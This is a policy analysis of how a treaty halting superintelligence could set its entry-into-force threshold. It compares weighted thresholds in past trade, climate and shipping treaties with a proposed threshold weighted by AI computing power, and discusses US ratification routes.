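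The emissions threshold, not the required number of states, delayed the Kyoto Protocol. Iceland became the 55th state to ratify on 23 May 2002, but the only industrialised states with a listed share of emissions that had ratified by then were Iceland, the Czech Republic and Romania, which together held 2.4 per cent. By the end of that year the ratifying states held about 44 per cent, and the protocol could enter into force only if Russia ratified or the United States reversed its position. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the protocol took effect 90 days later, more than seven years after its adoption.

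Russia benefited from the wait. It already had a generous target from 1997, which the UNFCCC lists as 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions, compared with 93 per cent for the United States. Russian emissions had fallen by about a third since 1990 because the economy had collapsed, so Russia could meet the target without effort and sell its spare allowances. After the American refusal it asked for more, and in November 2001 the other governments raised the credit it could claim for managing its forests from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The new figure equals about 5 per cent of Russia's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

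Russia also gained in trade. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and President Putin said that the EU's flexibility would help Kyoto's prospects in Russia. It is hard to say how much the trade deal contributed, since Russia had its own reasons for wanting to sell allowances. The American exit had also reduced the value of those allowances, because the United States would probably have been the largest buyer. Still, the sequence fits the bargaining problem described earlier, in which the last state to ratify can demand concessions from those that already have.

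Russia's ratification did little for the climate, which makes this case awkward for drafters. Russia's target required no cuts, and its spare allowances let other countries cut less. Its weight in the threshold came from its emissions in 1990, when it had a very different economy. Poland's ratification on 13 December 2002 took the total past 40 per cent. If the threshold had been 40 per cent and governments had ratified on the same dates, the protocol would have entered into force in March 2003, almost two years earlier and without Russia.

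The table was also incomplete, because it covered only the 34 industrialised parties that had submitted emissions reports by the day of adoption. Ukraine, a large emitter with its own Kyoto target, was not among them, so its ratification in April 2004 added nothing to the total.

### Two trade agreements that needed 85 per cent

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 set the main rules of world trade until the WTO replaced it in 1995. An early draft required a stated number of acceptances for entry into force, but a working party of Canada, France, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States preferred a threshold based on share of trade. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Report of the Tariff Negotiations Working Party* explains that a threshold of 85 per cent would bring in most of the important trading countries and leave some flexibility in case a few stayed out.

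That flexibility did not extend to the two largest traders, both of which sat on the working party. The original table of shares, reproduced in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, gave Britain 25.7 per cent and the United States 25.2 per cent, so either could block entry into force. A state's break-up can also complicate a weighted threshold. India and Pakistan had separated two months earlier, and the drafters gave them a joint share to divide by agreement. A revision in 1955 cut the British and American shares to about 20 per cent each, which was still enough to block.

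Neither country's veto affected the outcome. According to the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, only Liberia and Haiti accepted the agreement definitively, and Liberia withdrew in 1953. Haiti's share in the 1955 table was 0.1 per cent, so the agreement would not have entered into force even with a threshold of 1 per cent.

Governments saw little need to accept the General Agreement definitively because they were already applying it. WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement* sets out the protocol under which eight governments applied the agreement provisionally from 1 January 1948. They could keep existing laws that conflicted with much of it, and could leave on 60 days' notice. The working party had expected provisional application to last about six months, but it continued until the original agreement ended in the mid-1990s, by which time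 128 governments had joined. In 1955 the members agreed that a government could keep its exemption for old laws even after accepting definitively, but no more governments accepted.

The provisional protocol also had a named-state condition. All eight governments had to sign by 15 November 1947, sixteen days after the text was ready, and they did. Each wanted the tariff cuts it had just negotiated with the others.

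The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade pact that twelve countries signed in February 2016, is a better test of blocking power. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, the pact would enter into force once all twelve had ratified it. If they had not done so within two years, six would be enough, provided they accounted for at least 85 per cent of the group's combined gross domestic product (GDP) in 2013.

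Japan proposed the 85 per cent formula, as Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported during the negotiations. Malaysia's trade minister estimated in New Straits Times' *No TPP without US* (2016) that the United States had about 60 per cent of the group's GDP. The Diplomat's *TPP the ratification race is on* (2016) put the United States and Japan together at just under 80 per cent, which leaves Japan somewhat below 20 per cent but safely above 15. Since the other members could not reach 85 per cent without both countries, each had a veto, although the text did not mention one.

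Smaller countries could also have blocked the pact by acting together. Canada, Australia, Mexico, Singapore and Malaysia together held 15.2 per cent of the signatories' combined GDP, according to 2016 figures in Schott (2018), *The TPP*. The clause uses a slightly different year.

Japan gave notice of its ratification on 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump became president. Ten days later the United States told New Zealand, the depositary, that it would not join, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The eleven remaining countries had roughly 40 per cent of the original group's GDP, so they could not satisfy either condition without the United States.

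Because the original treaty could not be amended in the ordinary way before it entered into force, they signed a new one in March 2018, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP). It incorporated most of the old text by reference, suspended some provisions, and dropped the GDP test. The depositary's record, New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, gives the new condition as ratification by six signatories or half of all signatories, whichever is smaller. With eleven signatories, that meant six. IISD's *After sixth ratification, the Comprehensive and Progressive Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) to enter* (2018) reported that Australia became the sixth to ratify on 31 October 2018, after Canada, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand and Singapore. The treaty took effect on 30 December,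 less than ten months after signature.

The eleven rebuilt the deal because it was still worth having without the United States. Schott cites estimates that the original pact would have raised their combined income by 2.2 per cent, or $334 billion, and that a version without the United States would raise it by 1.0 per cent, or $158 billion. A halt to superintelligence would not still be worth having if the United States refused to join, so the ease of this rescue should not reassure anyone drafting an AI treaty.

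The new treaty also dropped a penalty for ratifying late. Under the TPP, if the pact started without all twelve signatories, any that ratified afterwards needed approval from the pact's governing commission to join. This gave the smaller countries a reason to hurry, but it put no pressure on the United States or Japan, because the pact could not start without them.

### Shipping treaties that no flag state could block

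Shipping treaties usually measure each state's share by the tonnage of the ships registered under its flag. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, could enter into force only once it was ratified by at least 15 states that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. No country had close to half, so none could block the treaty alone. Even so, by 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had ratified it, and together they had less than 1 per cent of the tonnage.

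The obstacle was that a state that joined had to accept rules on chemicals carried in bulk along with the rules on oil, and many governments found the chemical rules too difficult to carry out. After a series of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977, governments adopted a protocol in February 1978 that absorbed the original convention. The protocol kept the requirement of 15 states and half the tonnage but postponed the chemical rules until three years after entry into force. The combined treaty took effect on 2 October 1983. The Pacific countries, by contrast, rescued their pact by changing the threshold and keeping most of the obligations.

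The Hong Kong convention on ship recycling took longer still. It aims to protect workers and the environment when yards break up old ships, and governments adopted it on 15 May 2009. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force*, from the UN's shipping agency, lists three conditions:

- At least 15 states had to join.
- Their fleets had to make up at least 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage.
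- Their capacity to recycle ships had to equal at least 3 per cent of their own combined tonnage.

Drafters added the recycling condition so that the convention would not take effect with only shipping states and no recycling yards to regulate. Bangladesh, one of the largest recyclers, and Liberia, one of the largest flag states, deposited their documents on 26 June 2023. Shipping Australia (2023) credits Liberia with meeting the tonnage condition. The convention took effect exactly two years later, after the waiting period its text requires.

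The recycling condition is flawed because an extra ratification can push the treaty further from entry into force, which should never happen. Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, reported the figures on the day: 22 states, 45.81 per cent of world tonnage, and an annual recycling volume of 23.8 million gross tons, or 3.31 per cent of their fleets. Those fleets therefore came to about 720 million gross tons. If another flag state with 100 million gross tons and no recycling yards had joined that day, the recycling share would have fallen to 2.9 per cent and the condition would have failed. Drafters can prevent this by measuring each share against a fixed world total instead of against the states that have joined.

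Tonnage thresholds also count ships by where they are registered, which is often not where their owners are based. Foreign companies own most of Liberia's large fleet, for example. A threshold for AI could have the same problem if it counted chips by the country that houses them while companies elsewhere controlled their use.

### The quick ones: Montreal and Paris

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances set a start date of 1 January 1989. By then, it needed at least 11 ratifications from states that together met the two-thirds consumption threshold described earlier. If these conditions were met later, the protocol would start 90 days afterward. By most estimates, the United States and the European Community each accounted for somewhat less than a third of consumption, so probably neither could block the protocol alone, though the two together could. The European Community and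 most of its members ratified in mid-December 1988, and the protocol started on time.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that stayed outside it. No single state could stop the protocol from entering into force, so each had to take seriously the risk of facing those restrictions if it didn't join. A state whose ratification was required would not face that risk, because the treaty could not take effect without it.

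Article 21 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, quoted in Lewik's *Total global greenhouse gas emissions*, sets a threshold similar to Kyoto's: 55 parties with an estimated 55 per cent of emissions. But the Paris total covers all greenhouse gases and the whole world, so each large emitter has a smaller share than it would among industrialised countries alone. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18. If both had refused to ratify, the other countries would still have held about 62 per cent, enough to meet the emissions threshold.

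The United States and China helped bring the Paris Agreement into force. They deposited their documents together in Hangzhou, China, on 3 September 2016, a precedent for the joint deposit suggested earlier for an AI treaty. The European Union's ratification took the total past 55 per cent of global emissions on 5 October, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. The formula helped speed this up, but so did other things. Each government chose its own emissions target, President Obama joined without asking the Senate, and many governments wanted to finish before the American election on 8 November.

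### What the record can and cannot tell a drafter

The table counts from adoption, or from signature for the trade agreements, and includes any waiting period in the text.

| Treaty | Formula | Who could block alone | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT (1947) | 85% of members' trade | United States, Britain | Never; applied provisionally from 1948 |
| MARPOL (1973, revised 1978) | 15 states, 50% of merchant tonnage | Nobody | 9.9, or 5.6 from the revision |
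| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications, two-thirds of 1986 consumption | Probably nobody | 1.3 |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, 55% of industrialised states' 1990 CO2 | Nobody at first; Russia after the US refusal | 7.2 |
| Hong Kong convention (2009) | 15 states, 40% of tonnage, recycling equal to 3% of their fleets | No flag state; possibly a large recycler | 16.1 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 55 parties, 55% of world emissions | Nobody | 0.9 |
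| TPP (2016) | All 12, or after two years 6 with 85% of GDP | United States, Japan | Never |
| CPTPP (2018) | 6 signatories or half, whichever is smaller | Nobody | 0.8 |

The three fastest treaties had no state that could clearly block them alone, but other differences could also explain their speed. Paris let governments set their own targets. Montreal regulated a small group of chemicals for which companies expected to find substitutes. The Pacific countries had finished most of their negotiating before they signed the second text. MARPOL and the Hong Kong convention also gave no single state a veto, yet they were the slowest to take effect. The eight treaties are too few, and differ too much in subject, cost and period, to isolate the effect of the threshold.

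The two Pacific agreements come closest to a fair comparison, because eleven countries and most of the text stayed the same. Changing the condition allowed a treaty that could not enter into force to do so within ten months, but it did not bring in the United States. Kyoto supports the more modest claim that one state's power to block the treaty delayed it by about two years and led to some concessions.

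For a treaty that must have both the United States and China, the main advantage of a weighted threshold is that it tactfully avoids naming them. Drafters would have to set the threshold above 100 per cent minus the smaller of the two countries' shares. Each country would then have the same veto as if the treaty had named it, but so would any group of other states with a large enough combined share. Governments would also have to agree on the shares, and they have no accepted table of AI computing power comparable to the trade and emissions figures that earlier drafters used. Fixing the figures at a past date would give certainty, as the trade and climate negotiators found, but AI capacity shifts between countries much faster than trade does, so the table could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

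## Calculate a threshold based on computing power

Computing power is the obvious basis for a threshold in a treaty on superintelligence, because developers need many thousands of specialised chips to train a leading AI model, and inspectors can count chips more easily than research ideas.

Nobody appears to have proposed a compute-weighted threshold in detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) describes proposals that use compute thresholds to decide which AI systems to regulate, not when a treaty takes effect. One is the global compute cap discussed earlier, from Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The If Anyone Builds It draft gives each party one vote, however many chips it has.

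A drafter would therefore have to adapt the trade and climate treaties. A clause modelled on the Kyoto Protocol might read, "This treaty shall enter into force 30 days after ratification by states that together account for at least 86 per cent of the computing capacity listed in Annex A."

### How much computing power each country has

The best current figures are in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. It estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The estimate relies on customs records and Chinese production data.

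Other ways of counting give China anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent:

- **By owner:** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had over 70 per cent, and Google alone had about 25.
- **By large cluster:** Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States in May 2025, and 15 per cent in China.
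- **By access:** ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese users could reach, including smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. It arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, or 14 per cent.

| What is counted | United States | China | China could block alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by country, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 90% |
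| Large clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | 85% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70%, from five companies | Just over 5% | About 95% |
| Chips that users can reach | No estimate | 14% (range 9–24%) | 86% (range 76–91%) |

None of these figures is precise. The cluster data cover only about 10–20 per cent of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that reuses them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese part as a lower bound because so little is public. The American ownership figure is too low because it omits smaller American cloud companies and AI developers that own chips.

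The world total is also incomplete, because Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. ChinaTalk found roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents from smaller Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon. These make up only 1 per cent of the world total, but more than a fifth of what China has made for itself.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the United States has 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China has 15 per cent, and five other states have 3 per cent each.

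By the rule in the previous section, the United States can block the treaty at any threshold above 30 per cent, but China can block it only above 85 per cent. A treaty that must have both countries therefore needs a threshold above 85 per cent, but the five other states can then also block it if they all refuse. At 90 per cent, any four of the five can block it, and above 97 per cent, any one can.

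An 86 per cent threshold also stops the two powers from bringing the treaty into force by themselves. Together they hold 85 per cent, so they would need a third state to ratify.

A single threshold can have the same effect as naming the two powers only if China has more computing power than all the other states outside the United States combined. Let *a*, *c* and *r* be the shares of computing power held by the United States, China and all other states, and let *t* be the threshold. China can block the treaty only if the other states, including the United States, fall short of the threshold without it, so *t* must be greater than *a* + *r*. The two powers can bring the treaty into force alone only if *t* is no greater than *a* + *c*. Both conditions can hold only if *c* is greater than *r*.

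In the example, China has 15 per cent of computing power, only as much as the other states combined. On the October 2026 estimates, China has about 10 per cent and the other states have 18, so no single threshold can make China's ratification necessary without also requiring some of the other states to ratify. China can block entry into force only if the threshold is above 90 per cent, and the two powers together hold just 82. If the remaining 18 per cent is divided equally among six states, a threshold of 91 per cent requires at least three of them to ratify, so any four can block the treaty.

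China's veto would also depend on its share of computing power, which is small and poorly known. If that share turned out to be 8 per cent instead of 10, the rest of the world would hold 92 per cent and could bring the treaty into force without China. The American veto is much safer, because no plausible error in the data would remove it.

### Three repairs, compared with naming the two states

The treaty could set one threshold for the two leading powers and another for everyone else, much as the cocoa agreement did for exporters and importers. Suppose it requires 90 per cent of the two powers' combined computing power and 30 per cent of the others'. In the invented example, the United States has 82 per cent of the two powers' total and China has 18 per cent, so either could block entry into force. Any two of the five other states could meet the second threshold, so four would have to refuse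 to block it.

Capping each state's weight at 15 points reduces the American weight from 70 points to 15 and the world total to 45. The United States and China then have a third of the weight each, so either can block entry into force alone at a threshold of 70 per cent. But the five other states together also have a third, so they can block it too. The same groups can block as before, because the cap reduces only the American weight and China's weight is still no larger than the five others' combined.

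Square-root weighting counts each state by the square root of its share, which narrows the gap between large and small states. The United States has a weight of 8.37, China 3.87 and each of the other five states 1.73, or 40.0, 18.5 and 8.3 per cent of the new total. China's weight rises from 15 to 18.5 per cent, so it can block at a threshold of 82 per cent. But the other five states' combined weight rises much more, from 15 to 41.4 per cent, and any three of them can now block too.

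The table shows which states besides the two powers could block entry into force if each threshold were set just high enough to give China a veto. The last column uses the October 2026 estimates and again assumes that six other states have 3 per cent each. Its cap is 10 points, which matches China's share.

| Rule | Other blockers, invented example | Other blockers, 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|
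| Plain shares | All five together (at 86%) | Any four of six (at 91%) |
| Separate thresholds of 90% and 30% | Any four of five | Any five of six |
| Cap on weight | All five together (at 70%) | Any four of six (at 75%) |
| Square-root weights | Any three of five (at 82%) | Any two of six (at 86%) |
| Naming the two states | Nobody | Nobody |

Square-root weights make the problem worse, and a cap does not change it. Separate thresholds come closest to naming the required states. The group of leading powers has only two members and both must ratify, so the first threshold is in effect a named-state condition written as a percentage. Unlike a list of names, however, a percentage can fail to require both states. If the depositary counted chips by owner, China would have only about 7 per cent of the two powers' total, and the treaty could meet the 90 per cent threshold and enter into force without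 it.

The main argument for a formula is that it tactfully avoids naming states, but that argument is weak here. An annex showing one country with 70 per cent of the world's computing power would single out the United States as plainly as naming it in the article would. If governments still refuse to name states, separate thresholds are the least bad of these fixes.

### Decide which chips belong to which state

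In the trade and emissions treaties, it was fairly clear which exports or emissions belonged to each country, but chips are harder to assign. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent its chips to a Chinese firm, and all three countries would have some claim to them.

In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compare where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Counting by headquarters can give a very different result from counting by location. Swiss companies have nine positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. They add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of the work proves that a government controls the activity.

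The breakdown of China's computing power by ChinaTalk shows what is at stake.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 2.3% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 4.5% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 5.1% |

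If China declared only the chips it made or bought legally, its share would be 6.8 per cent. Including smuggled chips would raise the share to 9.1 per cent, and including rented capacity as well would raise it to 14.2 per cent. The lowest threshold that gives China a veto would then fall from just over 93 per cent to about 86 per cent. Both governments would therefore know that a dispute over which of these categories to count would determine whether China has a veto.

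**Location** is probably the best single rule, because a government can inspect the chips on its territory and cut off their power. It also matches the drafts' rules for declaring chip clusters. But it gives weight to host countries that may have little say over how companies use the chips. As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so their location does not determine who uses them.

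The threshold also needs a rule for chips in transit. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so this stockpile is nearly as large as ChinaTalk's count of everything Huawei has supplied. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs territory, and the chips were not in use. Negotiators could avoid this ambiguity by counting only installed chips.

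**Ownership** is easier to trace through company accounts, but counting by it would give American companies most of the world total and China very little. Counting by the **controlling company**, the parent at the top of a corporate chain, would shift even more weight to the United States, because chips owned by American companies' foreign subsidiaries would count as American. Neither rule accounts for who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest.

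**Rented capacity** should count toward the total of the country that hosts it. The host country or the owner can cut off a foreign customer, so the customer's government doesn't have secure control. Counting it any other way would also be very hard. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

### Smuggled, military and undeclared chips

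Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because successful smugglers leave little evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods. In the first, analysts added up the chips in criminal indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They guessed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total (range 10 to 80 per cent). After also allowing for false allegations and chips that never arrived, they reached a central estimate of 530,000.

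They then estimated sales inside China at 700,000, based on the number of dealers and the typical size of their orders. Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

The uncertainty about smuggled chips is large enough on its own to create or remove a veto. If China's share of computing power by ownership is just over 5 per cent without smuggled chips, including them would raise it to between about 7 and 13 per cent.

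Official records don't establish how many AI chips a country has received. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. American export licences don't show deliveries either. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), a House committee released records of approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but the entries read "Approved, not shipped".

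It is unclear whether China would declare its smuggled chips. Selling them is not illegal inside China, so a declaration would not admit a breach of Chinese law, but it might expose buyers and supply routes. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. The United States might also object to giving China treaty weight for chips acquired in breach of American controls.

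None of these estimates covers military computing. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, and they suggest less intrusive checks for sensitive sites, but those checks would begin only after the treaty took effect. For the entry condition, it would be simpler to leave military sites out of the count and cover them in the treaty's obligations. A government could then move chips into a military site to keep them out of the total, though this would reduce its own weight in the count.

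### Convert different chips into one unit

Most of the estimates use H100-equivalents, but sources define that unit differently. ChinaTalk compares peak 8-bit operations, which are calculations on short, less precise numbers. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It defines the unit as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or an equivalent score that adjusts for the length of the numbers. An H100 doubles its speed when it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit operations, so a chip that gains less from the switch counts as fewer H100-equivalents under the 8-bit definition than under the 16-bit one.

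Even official figures can support widely different estimates. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

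Peak speed also leaves out memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running models. If each H20 counted as one H100 and nothing else changed, China's share of the world's computing power would rise from about 9 per cent to 14.5 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because a fair measure would also re-rate every other chip, but it shows how much a technical annex could matter.

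The choice of unit affects growth rates too. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Arithmetic speed is the more sensible measure for a treaty that mainly limits training, and inspectors can check it against a chip's published specifications. A chip may fall short of those specifications in practice, and it is unclear how well Huawei's chips and software perform.

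### Decide who certifies the count

A compute-weighted threshold depends on a count of each state's computing power, and the best count would come from the treaty itself. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, states inventory their chips only after entry into force, but the depositary would need the figures before then to determine whether the threshold had been met. At that point there would be no inspectors, and no state would have to declare anything.

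Technology will not fill the gap soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the tools international proposals depend on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained, do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. Location checks are closer to use. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) reports growing interest among American policymakers in methods that show where a chip is. Such methods could support a count by territory, but a chip's location does not reveal who is renting it, and checks on new chips would miss older ones that lack the necessary software or hardware.

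That leaves three candidates to certify the count:

- **The states themselves.** They have the best access to their own data and the strongest reasons to misreport them.
- **An outside body.** Researchers have produced useful estimates, but Epoch AI relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and a government that disliked its share could easily dispute it.
- **The negotiators.** They could agree on a table of percentages and annex it to the treaty, as the trade and climate negotiators did.

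Of these, only a negotiated table would give the depositary a clear answer. Its figures could be inexact as long as the governments adopting it accepted them. But the United States and China would presumably insist on shares large enough to give each of them a veto. They could get the same result without bargaining over percentages if the treaty simply required both of them to ratify.

### Choose a date for the count

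AI computing power grows so fast that any fixed table soon covers only a small part of the total. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table below also uses a slower rate of 2.6-fold a year and assumes that no chips wear out.

| Time since the baseline | Baseline as a share of all chips, at 2.6-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth |
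|---|---|---|
| One year | 38% | 30% |
| Two years | 15% | 9% |
| Three years | 6% | 3% |

Growth in computing power changes countries' shares of the world total only if their growth rates differ, which they probably will. In the invented example, one of the five small states might attract many new data centres, so that its computing power grows sixfold a year for two years while everyone else's grows 2.6-fold a year. It would then have 14.1 per cent of the world total, and China's share would fall from 15 per cent to 13.3.

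With an 86 per cent threshold, a state needs more than 14 per cent of computing power to block entry into force on its own. If the table of shares is fixed, China keeps its veto and the newcomer still counts for 3 per cent, although it now has more computing power than China. If the depositary updates the shares, the newcomer gains a veto and China loses its own, so the treaty could enter into force without China, one of the two states it most needs.

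An updated count also rewards the behaviour the treaty is meant to stop. A state that wants to gain or keep blocking power has to build or import chips at least as fast as its rivals. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit annual chip production, but only after entry into force, so nothing would restrain this race while ratification was pending.

A state that hides chips makes it easier for the treaty to take effect without it. Suppose China declares only 5 of its 15 points in the example. The declared world total falls to 90, and the other states hold 94 per cent of it, enough to bring the treaty into force without China. Hiding chips would therefore hurt a government that wanted to block the treaty, but help one that wanted its rivals bound while it stayed outside, because the treaty would take effect and the hidden chips would be harder to find. The United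 States could still block the treaty if it noticed the underreporting in time.

If negotiators use a compute-weighted threshold, they should fix each state's share at a date before the talks began, so that no state can build or hide chips to change its weight. The shares would then become outdated, which would do more damage than it did to the Kyoto Protocol, whose shares were already seven years old when governments adopted it. Negotiators could let the shares expire after a year or two, but renewing them would reopen the bargaining and give every government another chance to stall.

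### Other quantities to weigh

A treaty could weight countries by **chip production** instead of by the chips they already have. Factories are few and hard to hide, and Scher and colleagues think existing production is quite feasible to monitor. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. If the table counted chips where they are made, Taiwan would hold nearly all the weight. Since Taiwan could not ratify as a state, no threshold much above 10 per cent could be met.

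Counting chips by the designer's nationality would avoid that problem but leave China with almost no weight. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. For China to have a veto, the threshold would have to be above 96 per cent in 2026 and probably closer to 99 per cent by 2028.

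Another possibility is to count only the computing power of the **leading developers**. Much of the world's capacity runs other services, and Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of it. The users explorer gives these central estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
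| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the world total. All five belong to American companies, so a table limited to them would give China no weight. It would also raise questions about nationality, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A single contract can also change the figures. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

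Frontier training capacity is the best basis for the threshold because it measures what a halt would stop. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on a database of notable AI models, shows the United States and China with nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. This is the one quantity of which China probably has more than all other countries outside the United States combined, as a single threshold requires. For example, if the United States had 80 per cent, China 18 and the rest 2, a 90 per cent threshold would require both powers to ratify without giving anyone else a veto.

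However, the data are much too limited to support a legal condition. They cover only published models, so a secret training run would not count toward a country's share, and one very large run could change the annual shares sharply. Companies also rarely disclose how much computing power they use for training. The depositary would have to verify those figures to establish that the United States and China must both ratify, whereas a clause naming the two countries would require this without any data.

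## Estimate how long the required ratifications would take

If the treaty names the United States and China, it can enter into force only after both have ratified it. Past cases suggest this takes roughly four to ten months from signature when both governments want the treaty, but it can take decades when one of them has doubts.

### Three ways for the United States to join

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues call this rule the highest bar to ratification in any democracy in *Signed but Not Sealed*. After signature, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee holds hearings and drafts a resolution of consent, often with conditions. If the full Senate approves the resolution, the president signs and deposits the document of ratification.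 No step has a deadline, so the committee can hold a treaty for decades.

The November 2026 elections made that bar easier to clear. Republicans had held 53 seats to the Democrats' 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). On 12 November, with Alaska still uncalled, Higham (2026) reported in *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* that Democrats would hold at least 55. If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat is in favour, a treaty needs 12 Republican votes instead of 20. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010.

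The president's party also matters. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty by 88 votes to 2 under Nixon and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5 under Reagan, but New START by only 71 to 26 under Obama. A Republican president who wanted an AI treaty could probably win the 12 votes. The new Senate sits from January 2027 to January 2029, so a different Senate might vote on a treaty signed late in 2028.

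The president can also avoid the two-thirds vote. The table assumes 55 Democrats, all in favour.

| Route | Approval needed | Republican senators needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | 12 | 34 senators can block it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 5 | The Senate may insist on a treaty |
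| Sole executive agreement | None | 0 | The president's own powers and existing laws |

**A congressional-executive agreement** is an international agreement that Congress approves by ordinary law. The United States joined the World Trade Organization this way. Congress also used this route for arms control in 1972, when both houses approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 allows this route because it requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner".

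But the Senate dislikes losing its special role. When it approved New START, it declared that agreements of this kind should come to it as treaties. The courts would probably decline to settle the dispute, since in 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed a similar challenge to the North American Free Trade Agreement as a political question.

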